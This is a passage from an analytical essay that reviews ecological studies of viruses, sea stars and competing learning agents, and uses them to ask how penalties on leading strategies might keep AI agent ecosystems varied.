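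Real viruses add another delay, because they need time to multiply inside a cell. Roughgarden (2024), in *Lytic/Lysogenic Transition as a Life-History Switch*, uses the example of a virus that takes 15 minutes to burst a bacterium that could otherwise double in 20. The number of viruses released therefore reflects how many bacteria there were 15 minutes earlier. In the classical model, which Campbell proposed in 1961, crowding among the bacteria dampens the swings and this delay amplifies them. Roughgarden doubts that model, partly because it implies large swings in the guts of large mammals, for which there is no evidence. Roughgarden's own model is stable because a cell's surface has a limited number of places where viruses can attach. If a regulator penalized AI agents based on each strategy's share in the last quarter, the penalty would have a similar delay and could overshoot in the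 same way.

Swings are most dangerous in small populations. Xue and Goldenfeld also simulated their ten strains as individual bacteria and viruses that reproduce, meet and die at random. They set the size of the system at 1,000, so a density of 0.025 means about 25 bacteria per strain. Strains soon began to die out by chance, and variety only fell because nothing could bring a lost strain back. After each strain disappeared, its virus died out too because it had no hosts.

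The equations don't capture this because a density can shrink to a millionth and recover, while a population that loses its last bacterium can't. All ten strains pass the test of whether they can invade when rare, since a scarce strain's viruses decay and let it grow. But the test measures average growth, and a strain with only a handful of members can die out by chance even if its average growth is positive.

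Xue and Goldenfeld then let bacteria mutate into a neighbouring strain, and let viruses mutate to match. They ran 100 simulations at each mutation rate and found three regimes:

- At low rates, the system still collapsed, because strains died out before mutants could replace them.
- At intermediate rates, such as 0.015, most strains stayed close to extinction. Now and then a mutant that happened to meet few viruses grew to dominate, its viruses caught up with it, and another strain took its place.
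- At high rates, such as 1, all ten strains stayed near 0.025 and the Shannon index approached its maximum.

The viruses contribute less to the third result than it may seem. With growth rates between 0.75 and 1.20, a mutation rate of 1 means that a bacterium changes strain about as often as it divides. Mutation that fast would keep resupplying rare strains even without viruses. The intermediate regime is more realistic, and in it the check produces a series of temporary winners. There would be little variety at any one moment, although no strain would dominate for long.

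Maslov and Sneppen (2017) modeled such booms and busts in *Population cycles and species diversity in dynamic Kill-the-Winner model of microbial ecosystems*. In their model, bacterial species grow at different rates until a virus suddenly cuts one species' population to, say, a thousandth of its size. The larger a species' population, the more likely a virus is to hit it. In one run, the three fastest-growing of eight species survived about 100 collapses and the rest died out. More frequent and more severe collapses let more species survive, because they interrupt the competition before the fastest-growing species can far outnumber the others.

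That prediction depends on every collapse leaving something to regrow. In the main model, a collapse multiplies a population by a fraction, so the population never reaches zero. In a variant, a collapse can wipe out a species, but a single newcomer soon replaces it. Xue and Goldenfeld also mention that the surrounding water can restock a patch that has lost a strain. The viruses make room for rare strains, but those strains have to come from another source, as with strategies that spread by copying.

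### How strains escape

Mutation can also make a strain immune to its virus. If only the slowest of Xue and Goldenfeld's ten strains becomes immune, it grows until competition alone stops it, at eT = 0.75, so T = 7.5. The other nine strains still have their viruses and stay at 0.025 each, so the immune strain makes up 97% of the bacteria. The population hasn't collapsed, because the other strains can still grow when they are rare, but it has little diversity. If the fastest strain becomes immune instead, T rises to 12 and the other nine die out.

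Thingstad, Våge and colleagues (2014), in *A theoretical analysis of how strain-specific viruses can control microbial species diversity*, report that resistant mutants often take over quickly when researchers put one bacterial strain together with one virus in the laboratory. Natural seawater, by contrast, contains many viruses and mostly susceptible bacteria. They suggest that the laboratory populations are at an early stage of a long arms race between bacteria and viruses.

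The race starts when a virus limits the original strain and leaves nutrients unused. A resistant mutant grows on those nutrients and becomes common, which makes it a good target for a mutant virus. That virus reduces its numbers, which frees nutrients for the next resistant strain. In one example, where each new defence slows growth by 10%, about 20 strains accumulate before the newest is too scarce to support another virus.

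However, all 20 strains belong to one species, so this kind of variety may be shallow. *What difference does it make if viruses are strain-, rather than species-specific?* (2015) points out that viruses that attack individual strains don't directly limit the whole species, which can become very common by having many strains, each with its own virus. Fuhrman and Schwalbach describe a 1993 field study consistent with this. The dominant strains of the marine bacterial genus *Synechococcus* tended to resist the viruses around them, and the genus persisted throughout. A penalty on each version of an AI model would have the same loophole, since a developer could divide one dominant model into many nearly identical versions.

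### Bacteria with and without their viruses

The most direct test of the theory is to add a virus to a pair of competitors with a known winner. Brockhurst, Fenton and colleagues (2006) did this with two species of bacteria in 192 small bottles, in *The impact of phages on interspecific competition in experimental populations of bacteria*. *Pseudomonas fluorescens* dominates at 14°C and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* at 28°C, so the researchers could change the winner by changing the temperature. At each temperature, they divided the bottles equally among four treatments: no virus, a virus of *P. fluorescens*, a virus of *P. aeruginosa*, or both viruses. Every day for eight days, they opened three bottles from each treatment at each temperature and identified 100 colonies from each bottle.

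At 14°C, the virus of the stronger species reduced that species' numbers and the weaker species increased, so the mixture became more even and stayed that way. The virus of the weaker species had no significant effect. With both viruses present, the mixture was again more even than with neither, which fits the theory that a virus does little harm to a scarce host. This is encouraging for anyone designing a check, because the same rule can apply to all agents and the designer doesn't have to predict the winner.

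At 28°C, the virus of the stronger species made the mixture more even for only a few days. By the end of the experiment, one species dominated in all the bottles. Brockhurst and colleagues offer two explanations: bacteria were more numerous in the warmth, which may have intensified competition, and the virus of *P. aeruginosa* was less effective. Its effect on that species' numbers was not quite statistically significant. Earlier studies had found that *P. fluorescens* and its virus keep adapting to each other, but *P. aeruginosa* and its virus don't. A check may stop working if its target can adapt to it but the check can't adapt in response.

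Brockhurst and colleagues call their support for the theory "equivocal". Their experiment shows that a virus can make the two species' shares more even. It can't show that a virus prevents extinction, because both species survived in every bottle, including those without viruses.

Experiments with seawater include far more species but give researchers less control. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Viral control of biomass and diversity of bacterioplankton in the deep sea*, collected water from a depth of 2,000 metres in the western Pacific. They left some of it with its normal viruses and used filters to prepare a version with about 40% fewer. After 12 days, the Shannon diversity index had fallen from 5.7 to 4.7 with normal viruses and to 2.0 with fewer. Bacteria had also become about three times as numerous in the water with fewer viruses.

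The size of that difference is uncertain because each treatment had only two replicates. The index also fell with normal viruses, so confinement in a bottle reduced variety by itself. When the researchers measured RNA, a rough guide to which bacteria are active, the gap was much smaller, at 3.9 against 3.1. Fuhrman and Schwalbach had found a subtler effect in water from Santa Monica Bay. After five days, viruses had reduced the share of the most common group, but it was still the most common. Fuhrman and Schwalbach argue that small effects over a few generations would add up over months.

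Unlike the other two seawater experiments, *An Explicit Test of Kill the Winner* (Connors, Coker and colleagues, 2026) measured which bacteria the viruses killed. In 25 weekly experiments over two Antarctic summers, the researchers mixed fresh seawater with different amounts of filtered seawater. One filter removed protists, the single-celled predators that eat bacteria, and a finer one removed viruses as well. Bacteria in more diluted water meet fewer protists or viruses and should grow faster. The increase in growth shows how much protists and viruses normally kill, and comparing the two filters separates the viruses' share from the protists'. DNA sequencing let the researchers measure this for each kind of bacterium.

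Only some of the fast-growing bacteria suffered heavy losses, which is not what we would expect if viruses killed every winner. *Marinomonas*, with a predicted doubling time of 1.6 hours, lost heavily to viruses after blooms of algae, but many other bacteria with predicted doubling times under five hours had only moderate losses. *Pelagibacter*, which grows slowly but was among the most abundant, also had high losses. Connors and colleagues call this pattern "kill select winners" and suggest that bacteria may have to be both fast-growing and sufficiently common before viruses kill them in large numbers.

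The Antarctic study used growth rates predicted from genes rather than measured directly, which may have blurred the pattern. It also didn't test whether the killing preserved variety. The bacteria's Shannon index, a measure of diversity, did not change significantly from month to month, even though the pressure from viruses and protists did. In the ten-strain model, a single fast strain that escapes its virus takes over. That did not happen in the Antarctic, so other limits, perhaps the changing supply of nutrients, probably hold back fast-growing bacteria that escape their viruses.

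### Viruses that spare the winner

Viruses may also spare the most successful bacteria because killing them brings no advantage. Many viruses can insert their genes into a bacterium's own and lie dormant, so that the bacterium copies them whenever it divides. According to the rival theory, "piggyback the winner", viruses do this more when bacteria are abundant. The University of Hawaii (2016) reported the study that proposed this theory.

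Roughgarden's model explains why a virus might switch to dormancy. Natural selection favours whichever strategy makes the virus multiply faster, and a dormant virus multiplies as fast as its host. The model predicts more dormancy in richer environments, which fits the newer theory better than the older one. A dormant virus may even carry genes that help its host, such as genes for antibiotic resistance, and so add to a successful bacterium's advantage.

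Coutinho, Silveira and colleagues looked for the pattern in samples from the Tara Oceans expedition (*Marine viruses discovered via metagenomics shed light on viral strategies throughout the oceans*, 2017). They found fewer viruses per host where hosts were more abundant, and took this as support for piggybacking. But a falling ratio doesn't mean each bacterium is safer. Suppose one patch of water has 100 hosts and 1,000 viruses, and an equal patch has 400 hosts and 2,000 viruses. The ratio falls from ten to five, yet a bacterium in the second patch is surrounded by twice as many viruses. In Xue and Goldenfeld's equations, the risk to a bacterium depends on the density of viruses, pV, so the risk doubles.

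Resistance could also lower the ratio, since strains that defend themselves well are common and support few viruses. Coutinho and colleagues reply that earlier work found the decline but no link to resistance. In the Antarctic, however, dormancy was evidently rare, even when bacteria were multiplying quickly. Connors and colleagues treated seawater every week with a chemical that wakes dormant viruses, and the number of viruses never increased significantly. Viruses may well kill the most successful bacteria in some waters and lie dormant inside them in others.

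The difference between the two theories determines whether a designed check works, because a check fails if it weakens as a strategy nears complete takeover. Suppose the penalty in the two-strategy model were c times x(1 − x), where x is the strategy's own share. The penalty would rise until a strategy had half the population and then fall. Once A was close to 100%, both strategies would face almost no penalty, and A would earn 1.10 against B's 1.00. B could then never grow from a small share, however large c was.

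### One enemy for each strain, or one for all

If a single virus attacked all ten strains equally, it would reduce each strain's growth rate by the same amount, pV, and the fastest would still grow 0.45 faster than the slowest. The fastest strain would therefore displace the others, as it would without the virus, but its density would be much lower. Similarly, a flat fee on every AI agent would not stop the most successful strategy from displacing the rest.

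Marantos, Mitarai and Sneppen (2022), in *From kill the winner to eliminate the winner in open phage-bacteria systems*, simulated a patch of ocean where new strains of bacteria and viruses keep arriving. Each new virus attacked the one strain that had no enemy yet, and attacked each of the other strains with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1. Variety was greatest at 0, when every virus had a single host, and declined as viruses attacked more strains.

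Shared hosts reduce variety in two ways. First, viruses that depend on the same bacteria compete, so fewer kinds of virus survive. This also limits the bacteria, because if they all live on one nutrient, their strains can outnumber the virus strains by at most one. Second, a strain that supports many viruses can harm neighbouring strains by exposing them to those viruses. In the simulations, whenever a slower strain eliminated the fastest one, at least one virus infected both.

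Two strains can coexist with one shared virus only if the slower strain is less exposed to it, and even then only within a narrow range of conditions. Outside that range, one strain eliminates the other. A predator that eats many species can therefore protect variety if it does enough extra harm to the strongest competitor, as some sea stars do.

In 80% to 90% of the stable simulated ecosystems, each virus still specialized in a different main host, even if it could infect others. When a new virus had a 5% chance of attacking each additional strain, slow-growing bacteria made up a larger part of the community than when each virus could attack only one strain, but there were fewer strains in total.

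Shipboard experiments are consistent with the main result. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Trade-Offs between Competitive Ability and Resistance to Top-Down Control in Marine Microbes*, diluted either the protists in seawater, which eat many kinds of bacteria, or both the protists and the viruses. Bacteria that grew faster without these enemies were also killed faster by them. This held in all six experiments for protists and viruses together, but in only four for protists alone. Diluting the protists reduced the number of kinds of bacteria, and diluting both enemies also made the kinds less equal in abundance. Yang and colleagues caution that protists and viruses together kill more bacteria than protists alone, so the stronger effect may not be due to the viruses' specialization.

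A virus that infects two competing strains can still act like a specialist if it reaches the more successful one more easily. Ruan, Vinod and Johnson (2025), in *Phage-mediated peripheral kill-the-winner facilitates the maintenance of costly antibiotic resistance*, grew a fast strain of *E. coli* with a slower, antibiotic-resistant one on a surface without antibiotics. The same virus could infect both. Fast-growing cells crowd the outer edge of a colony, where food is plentiful but viruses arrive first. Without the virus, the slow strain's share of the area fell from about half to less than 0.7% in ten days. With the virus, a tetracycline-resistant strain's final share was nearly ten times as large, though still under 7%. A streptomycin-resistant strain, which grew even more slowly, did not persist with or without the virus. Ruan and colleagues attribute this to the larger difference in growth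 rates, which matches the two-strategy model's condition that a check must exceed the payoff gap.

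## Sea stars that eat the strongest competitor

The best-known example of a predator that protects variety comes from the rocky Pacific coast of North America. Barnacles, seaweeds and mussels there compete for space to attach to the rock, and the California mussel crowds out the others. Its main predator is the ochre sea star, which also eats barnacles and limpets.

In the 1960s, the ecologist Robert Paine used a crowbar to pry the sea stars off a strip of shore 8 metres wide and 2 metres high at Mukkaw Bay in Washington State. *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment* (Lafferty and Suchanek, 2016) reports that young barnacles then settled in huge numbers, followed by mussels, which replaced barnacles, seaweeds and other species. The number of species attached directly to the rock fell from 15 to 8. Paine introduced the word "keystone" for such predators in 1969.

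The original evidence was thin. Paine described the experiment on a single page of a paper that mostly compared food webs in different places, and later called the paper "a rush job". But the central result has held up. Paine found something similar in New Zealand, and Robles, Desharnais and colleagues repeated the removal in British Columbia with untouched shores for comparison (*Complex equilibria in the maintenance of boundaries*, 2009). Over three years, mussel beds spread down the shore where the researchers kept removing sea stars and stayed in place where they didn't.

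### Why mussels and their rivals coexist

Under "kill the winner", a strain's losses rise as it succeeds. Keystone predation instead depends on which prey the predator prefers. Sea stars protect variety because mussels, one of their favourite foods, are also the best competitors for space. A predator that preferred seaweed would speed the mussels' takeover.

However, a fixed attack on the strongest competitor doesn't by itself produce a mixture. Suppose that in the two-strategy model the attack lowers A's payoff by a fixed amount h, whatever A's share, and doesn't affect B's. A's payoff is then 1.10 − h and B's is 1.00. A still takes over if h is 0.05, and B takes over if h is 0.15, so the population ends up with one strategy in both cases.

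The tide solves this problem on the shore. Sea stars climb to feed when the water rises and retreat when it falls, because heat and dry air can kill them. Mussels high on the shore therefore face less predation than those lower down, as if h were 0.05 on the upper shore and 0.15 on the lower. Mussels dominate the upper shore and their rivals dominate the lower, so both survive. A similar check on AI agents might be a charge on the leading model that applies only in some markets.

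Such a charge is easier to apply in one respect, because it doesn't require measuring shares. But the regulator has to know which strategy is the strongest competitor, which isn't necessary when the penalty depends on share. A fixed charge on the wrong model would help the real leader.

### Do sea stars attack harder as mussels spread?

Sea stars might also act as a density-dependent check, if each mussel is more likely to be eaten as mussels become more common. The evidence partly supports this. *Responses of a Key Intertidal Predator to Varying Recruitment of Its Prey* (Robles, Sherwood-Stephens and Alvarado, 1995) reports that sea stars gather where many young mussels have settled and disperse as those mussels dwindle. The researchers reproduced both movements by adding young mussels to beds and removing them. Over the seven-year study, the number of new mussels varied a good deal from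 year to year, but the lower edge of the beds hardly moved.

*Species Interaction Strength* (Menge, Blanchette and colleagues, 2004) measured predation at 14 sites along 1,300 kilometres of coast by moving mussels into the sea stars' feeding zone. Predation was high where sea stars were dense, and those sites often had many young mussels arriving too.

So sea stars eat more mussels where there are more young ones to eat. For this to be a density-dependent check, the risk to each mussel must also rise as mussels become more common. Neither finding establishes that, because if the number of mussels doubles and sea stars eat twice as many, each mussel runs the same risk as before. The steady lower edge suggests that sea stars keep pace with the supply of young mussels, which is enough to keep the edge in place but might not push back a spreading species.

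The sea stars also respond to young mussels rather than to the share of rock that mussels cover. Mussels' share is highest on shores covered in old, large mussels, but these are harder to open, so sea stars have little reason to gather there. The penalty c · x(1 − x) similarly fades as a strategy nears complete takeover.

In the 2009 experiment, Robles and colleagues also tested what happens when sea stars can't thin out as food runs short. They kept adding sea stars to some of the shores, which ended up with about three times as many as the untouched ones. The lower edge of the mussel beds moved up the shore, and one bed whose edge had been stable since 1990 disappeared. As small prey ran out, the sea stars ate even mussels more than 10 centimetres long, which biologists had considered highly resistant to attack.

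The added sea stars also ate the mussels' competitors. The researchers scraped a plot bare on each shore near the start of the experiment. After 30 months, seaweed and bare rock made up 63% of the plots on shores with added sea stars, compared with 27% on untouched shores. Small barnacles sparsely covered most of the rest of the plots with added sea stars. A penalty based on a strategy's share of the population stays small for a rare strategy, but a predator that also eats the weaker competitors can be too strong.

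### Variety on the rock and variety in the mussel bed

Paine counted only the species attached directly to the rock. Paine stressed this later, but Lafferty and Suchanek found that only 1% of the papers citing the experiment mention it. The omission matters because a mussel bed is itself a habitat. Barnacles and seaweeds grow on the shells, worms live in the silt underneath, and snails and small crabs move about in the gaps. Suchanek had sampled such beds in the 1970s at Tatoosh Island and Shi Shi in Washington State, and the two ways of counting give opposite answers:

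| What is counted | Sea stars present | Sea stars nearly absent |
|---|---|---|
| Species attached directly to the rock | 15 to 18 | 8 |
| The whole community | about 45 | over 300 |

Lafferty and Suchanek conclude that removing the predator lowers one kind of diversity and raises another. The increase is more certain than its size, because the count of 300 species pools 54 samples from four sites, and searching a larger area turns up more species.

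Sea stars could well increase variety when species are counted over the whole shore. Mussels survive high on the shore even where sea stars are common, and 39 of the 54 samples came from the upper and middle shore. Many of the 300 species would therefore remain on the coast with sea stars present, alongside the species that need open rock lower down.

None of these ecologists studied AI, so applying their findings to it is an inference. A dominant model may support many different agents, as a mussel bed supports worms and snails, because developers build very different products on it. A penalty that drives developers away from that model would increase the variety of base models in use. It could also reduce the variety of agents, if some developers can't afford to rebuild theirs on another model. In that case, a regulator who counted only models would report a success even though the variety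 of agents had fallen.

Whether to count base models or agents depends on what the check is for. Agents matter more for keeping a wide range of services, but base models matter most for preventing a flaw from hitting everyone at once, since 300 different agents can inherit the same defect. Similarly, when winter storms tear whole patches of mussels off the rock, whatever lives on the shells goes with them. This comparison overstates the risk in one respect, because a developer can move an agent to another model. The loss of variety would depend on how difficult or expensive that move is.

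### The die-off that began in 2013

In 2013, sea star wasting disease began to kill sea stars along the coast from Mexico to Alaska. Affected animals develop lesions, lose their arms and disintegrate. The disease struck more than 20 species. It removed sea stars, as Paine had in his experiment, but over a much larger area than any researcher could have cleared.

*Sea Star Wasting Disease in the Keystone Predator Pisaster ochraceus in Oregon* (Menge, Cerny-Chipman and colleagues, 2016) compares predation in summer 2014 with earlier measurements. Since 1990, the researchers had periodically moved mussels into plots low on the shore, fenced sea stars out of some plots, and recorded how quickly the mussels disappeared. By September 2014, the density of sea stars had fallen by 59% to 84%, depending on the site. Predation that summer was far below its earlier average at five of six sites. It had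 dropped even where sea stars were still fairly numerous, perhaps because sick animals feed less, in which case the check on mussels failed before most of the sea stars had gone.

*Marine heatwave and keystone predator loss drive broad‐scale decline and hinder recovery* (Gerraty, Cox‐Ammann and colleagues, 2026) followed the aftermath in Oregon and California for a decade. Before the outbreak, the total weight of sea stars at each site averaged 60% of the highest ever recorded there. The average fell to 26% in 2013–2016, then rose to 45% in 2017–2024, about three quarters of its level before the outbreak.

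Meanwhile, mussel cover at 13 sites rose by 7.5 percentage points, and the lower edge of the mussels' range moved about 13 centimetres down the shore. The upper edge, which depends on heat and drying rather than on sea stars, did not move significantly. We would expect this pattern if the mussels spread because the sea stars were missing.

The harm the mussels did to other species is harder to measure, because a severe marine heatwave struck between 2014 and 2016. The sea palm, a kelp that competes with mussels for space, fell from 56 plants per square metre to 4 during the heatwave and recovered only to 12 afterwards. Gerraty and colleagues attribute the crash to heat and think mussels hindered the recovery by moving onto rock the kelp had occupied. Sea palm spores usually settle within 2 metres of their parent, so a patch that dies out may never return, even if sea stars clear the rock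 again.

### Mussels that outgrow their predator

Young sea stars arrived in unusually large numbers after the die-off. Moritsch and Raimondi (2018), in *Reduction and recovery of keystone predation pressure after disease‐related mass mortality*, found that by 2017 the number of sea stars was close to or above its long-term average in three of the nine regions they studied. But the sea stars' total weight was still below 40% of normal in all but one region. A sea star takes three to five years to reach full size, and small ones can't eat large mussels, so the number of sea stars was a poor measure of how well they kept mussels in check.

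Mussels kept growing in the meantime. Moritsch and Raimondi compare two earlier experiments that suggest how long a shore can go without sea stars before the mussels' spread becomes hard to reverse. One researcher removed sea stars for three years, and the mussels' spread reversed within three years of the predators' return. When Paine removed them for five years, many mussels grew too large for sea stars to eat, and the change lasted much longer. The experiments also differed in other conditions, so the threshold may not lie between three and five years everywhere.

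The same thing may have happened after the die-off. Smith, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Keystone interdependence*, found that the average mussel on the Monterey Peninsula in California grew from 38 to 48 millimetres, and they judge that mussels there have reached sizes that protect them from sea stars. The experiment with extra sea stars showed that this protection isn't complete, but overcoming it took three times the usual number of predators. A returning sea star population that still weighs less in total than it used to is unlikely to do the same.

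If a check lapses for long enough, it may therefore have to be stronger when it returns. The two-strategy model doesn't include this effect, because A's payoff doesn't depend on how long A has been ahead. But a leading AI company could use a few unregulated years to gain customers, data and money, and the old penalty might then be smaller than the new payoff gap, though this too is an inference.

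### Did other predators take over?

Sea otters came closest. Smith and colleagues watched otters feed around the Monterey Peninsula and found that mussels rose from about 7% of their foraging effort before the sea star die-off to about 18% afterwards. The average number of independent otters also rose, from 373 to 535, partly because of a surge in sea urchins. Otters seem to turn to mussels when mussels become plentiful, which is closer to a density-dependent check than a fixed preference would be.

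But the otters' response began only in 2016, about three years after the sea stars died, because the mussels first had to spread low enough on the shore and grow large enough to be worth eating. It also didn't return mussels to their earlier level. At four sites, they covered an average of 18.4% of the sampled area in 2013–2021, compared with 5.4% in 2009–2012. Otters may have slowed the spread, and because they eat large mussels, they could still help reverse it.

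The evidence on crabs is more dramatic but less informative. For *Can crabs kill like a keystone predator?* (2017), Hull and Bourdeau removed the sea stars from a site in northern California and set out small mussels low on the shore. After 16 days, nearly all the caged mussels were alive, compared with 26% of the uncaged ones, and broken shells and claw marks pointed to crabs. In the laboratory, crabs ate about 24 times as many mussels per day as sea stars of the same weight. But the field experiment covered only one partly sheltered site, where sea stars had always been scarce. Hull and Bourdeau also had no evidence that crabs ate more mussels after the die-off than before, so crabs may have been the main predator there all along.

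Neither substitute kept mussels from spreading across the wider region. Other kinds of sea star were unreliable backups because the same disease struck many of them. A penalty on AI agents would have a similar weakness if it depended on one agency, one marketplace or one monitoring model, because a single failure would lift the penalty on the leading strategy everywhere at once. Adding more monitors would help little if they all ran on the same model and missed the same violations. A second enforcer would also have to be working before the first one failed. If it took three years to respond, as the otters did, the leader could by then have grown too large for the penalty to restrain.

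## Learning agents that compete for limited room

Agents that depend on the same limited resource can hold each other back, because whatever one agent takes is gone for the rest. This doesn't require an enemy, such as a virus or sea star, that kills strong competitors. Researchers study this kind of competition with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents share an environment and each adjusts its behaviour based on the rewards it receives. Because all the agents are learning at once, the behaviour that earns the most reward keeps changing.

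In several of these experiments, agents that started out alike ended up behaving differently. This variety might last because crowding lowers what each agent earns, or because the environment already contains separate ways to earn. The distinction matters because a regulator of AI agents could charge for crowding but would find it much harder to create new kinds of work.

### Niches and checks

A niche is a source of reward that one strategy can use better than its rivals. Suppose 1,000 agents choose between two pools of work. The first pool yields 750 units of reward per round, the second yields 250, and the agents that specialize in a pool share its reward equally. The population settles at 750 agents in the first pool and 250 in the second, where each agent gets one unit per round. The two-strategy model gave the same 75:25 split with a penalty of c = 0.2, so the split alone isn't enough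 to tell whether a niche or a density-dependent check produced it.

The difference appears when a strategy is rare. If the second pool provided only 10 units, a lone specialist would get all 10 while everyone else got about 0.75, so even a tiny niche keeps its strategy in the population. By contrast, a penalty protects a weaker strategy only if the penalty is larger than the payoff gap.

Niches would not preserve specialists if an agent could work in both pools as well as a specialist works in one. Such a generalist would earn from both pools, and generalists would replace the specialists. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* (2013) reports this outcome in a model of evolution, where generalists evolved and diversity fell when being good at using one resource didn't make an organism worse at using another.

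### Growth that brings its own crowding

Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed Thomas Malthus's idea that a population grows when its income rises. Their agents belong to species, and all members of a species share one neural network. Each species spreads over many islands, which are separate copies of the same game. After each episode, the program adjusts the weight that a species gives to each island by

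αμ(φ − φ̄)

Here μ is the fraction of the species on that island, φ is the species' average reward there, φ̄ is its average reward across all islands, and α sets the speed of adjustment. A higher weight sends more of the species to that island next time. The rule closely resembles the replicator equation, since the species' share on an island grows when its reward there is above its average. A further term keeps a few members on islands with low rewards.

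The growth rule rewards success without limit, so the only check is the limited room on each island. Success makes an island more crowded, until the behaviour that succeeded stops working. Suppose 20 agents on an island earn 100 each, while the species averages 60 elsewhere. The island's population grows. If at 40 agents half of them are in each other's way and earn nothing, the average falls to 50, and the population shrinks unless the agents find another way to earn.

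Leibo and colleagues tested this in two games. In Clamity, each agent is a clam larva that swims around a 36-by-60 grid and can settle at any point in a 250-step episode. Once settled, it can't move, and it earns reward in proportion to the size of its shell. Shells that touch another clam's earn nothing. A larva that settles immediately earns a fairly good reward, but much richer patches of nutrients lie more than ten steps away, farther than it can see.

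Agents that trained alone always settled immediately, because each step of swimming lowered their reward until a patch came into view. With a curiosity bonus, they found a patch only occasionally. Agents from the crowded islands found the patches because they had to spread out to avoid each other, and they still swam to the patches when tested alone.

The standard alternative is self-play, in which a fixed number of copies of one network learn by playing each other. Leibo and colleagues used 32 copies, about the size the best islands had reached on their own. These agents also found the patches, but less consistently, and eventually went back to settling immediately. Crowding was therefore enough for agents to find the patches, and letting population size change with success seems to have helped them keep using them.

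But the discovery didn't require variety, since every successful agent does the same thing when tested alone. Crowding moved the population from a poor strategy to a better one, as a moderate penalty does in the two-strategy model when a strategy does better as more agents use it.

The second game, Allelopathy, is more relevant to the question. Agents eat two kinds of shrub, each of which suppresses the other's growth nearby. The reward per shrub rises as an agent keeps eating the same kind, up to 250, and drops back to 1 when it switches. Specialists do best, and those that eat different shrubs help each other, because clearing one kind makes room for the other. In a second version, the maximum reward is 8 for the common shrub and 250 for the rare one.

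Every condition had 960 agents. In both versions, four species of 240 earned more, both per agent and in total, than one species of 960 whose numbers on each island changed in the same way, and more than the fixed populations of self-play. Leibo and colleagues show these rewards only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. They explain that a single network must learn both ways of feeding and a rule for choosing between them, while separate networks can each learn just one way.

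However, the experiment couldn't have ended with one species displacing the others. A species could grow on one island only by shrinking on another, so each of the four always had 240 members however badly it did. The species could still have lost their variety by learning the same behaviour, but the two kinds of shrub rewarded them for differing. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, a review that Leibo co-wrote, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) judge that population pressure pushes agents towards under-used resources, but that this search has limits and often fails to reach outcomes that require cooperation.

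### When only the winner learns

Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, makes a bolder claim, that competition alone is enough to produce variety. Li's algorithm, NichePopulation, has eight learners that make forecasts in an environment that switches between "regimes", such as rising, falling, sideways and volatile markets. Each of its 500 rounds has four steps:

1. The environment enters a regime at random.
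2. Each learner chooses one of five forecasting methods. It keeps a separate estimate of each method's quality in each regime, draws a random guess from each estimate for the current regime, and uses the method with the highest guess. It therefore sometimes tries methods it knows little about.
3. Each learner gets a score. If the current regime is its favourite, the program multiplies the score by 1 + λα, where α is the learner's "affinity" for that regime and λ sets the size of the bonus.
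4. The learner with the highest score wins, and only the winner learns. It raises its estimate of the method it used, and its affinity for the regime moves a tenth of the way towards 1. The program then rescales the winner's affinities so that they add up to 1.

All learners begin with equal affinities, which gives them a score of 0 on Li's specialization index. A learner devoted to a single regime scores 1, and one with affinities of 82%, 6%, 6% and 6% scores 0.52. Li ran 30 trials in each of six domains. The last column compares the learners' accuracy with that of a population in which every learner always uses the single best method.

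| Domain | Regimes | Index without bonus | Index with bonus (λ = 0.3) | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 4 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 42% |
| Commodities | 4 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 37% |
| Weather | 4 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 29% |
| Solar irradiance | 4 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 18% |
| Urban traffic | 6 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Air quality | 4 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 10% |
| Average | | 0.33 | 0.75 | 27% |

Learners that chose methods at random averaged 0.13. Li concludes that competition causes specialization and that the bonus only speeds it up, but the bonus accounts for more than half of the final index. The bonus also doesn't reward learners for being rare, since a learner gets it in its favourite regime even if all the others share that favourite.

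Without the bonus, affinities don't affect a learner's behavior, so the index of 0.33 only measures how unevenly its wins are spread across regimes. Li attributes this unevenness to luck that compounds. A learner that happens to win in a rising market learns a good method for rising markets, so it wins there more often. This process rewards past success rather than imposing a penalty that grows with crowding.

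The index also measures each learner separately. If all eight specialized in rising markets, it would be 1 even though the population had no variety. Li's better evidence of variety is that the populations used 87% of the available methods on average. But in Li's table for cryptocurrency, the best method in each of the four regimes is always one of the same two, and the populations used 79% of the five methods available, so some of that variety must come from learners relying on inferior methods.

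The gain in accuracy may not come from having a varied population either. One learner that changed its method with the regime might do as well as eight specialists, and Li acknowledges that the experiments lack this comparison.

Li also compared NichePopulation with three standard multi-agent reinforcement learning methods, QMIX, MAPPO and IQL, in four of the domains. NichePopulation averaged 0.76 with the bonus and 0.29 without it, while the best standard method averaged 0.17. In weather forecasting, NichePopulation without the bonus scored 0.31, below the 0.33 of QMIX and IQL. Li didn't tune the standard methods, and the figures for QMIX and IQL are identical in all four domains, which is odd for two different algorithms.

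### Must the winner take all?

Li's main proposition is that if learners outnumber regimes and only the winner gains, a population in which two learners have identical affinities is not in Nash equilibrium, meaning at least one learner could gain by changing strategy alone. The proof starts from the fact that k equally good specialists in a regime worth V can each expect V/k, so a learner in a crowded regime should do better in an emptier one.

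The proof mistakenly divides the new regime's value by k − 1. The divisor should be k + 1, because a newcomer makes the crowd there larger. For example, eight learners might compete over four regimes worth 1 each. If five learners are in one regime and each of the others has one, a learner that leaves the crowd raises its expected payoff from 1/5 to 1/2. But when every regime has two learners, moving lowers a learner's payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, so nobody moves, even though each learner shares a specialty with another. The corrected argument shows that large crowds break up until the regimes are about equally full. It predicts only four kinds of specialist here, and adding learners just makes each group bigger.

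Learners in the algorithm can't actually move, since all eight compete in every regime. They can only become better or worse at winning there.

Li also calls winner-take-all competition a "structural necessity", arguing that softer competition would let learners hedge across niches, and cites the proposition as proof. The proposition doesn't address softer competition, and its payoff of V/k is also what each of k specialists would get if they split the reward equally. Li leaves experiments with several winners or proportional rewards to future work.

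The claim is plausible for this algorithm because a learner stores its estimates for each regime separately, so getting better in one doesn't make it worse in another. If the losers learned too, all eight learners could become good at every regime, like the generalists in the evolution model.

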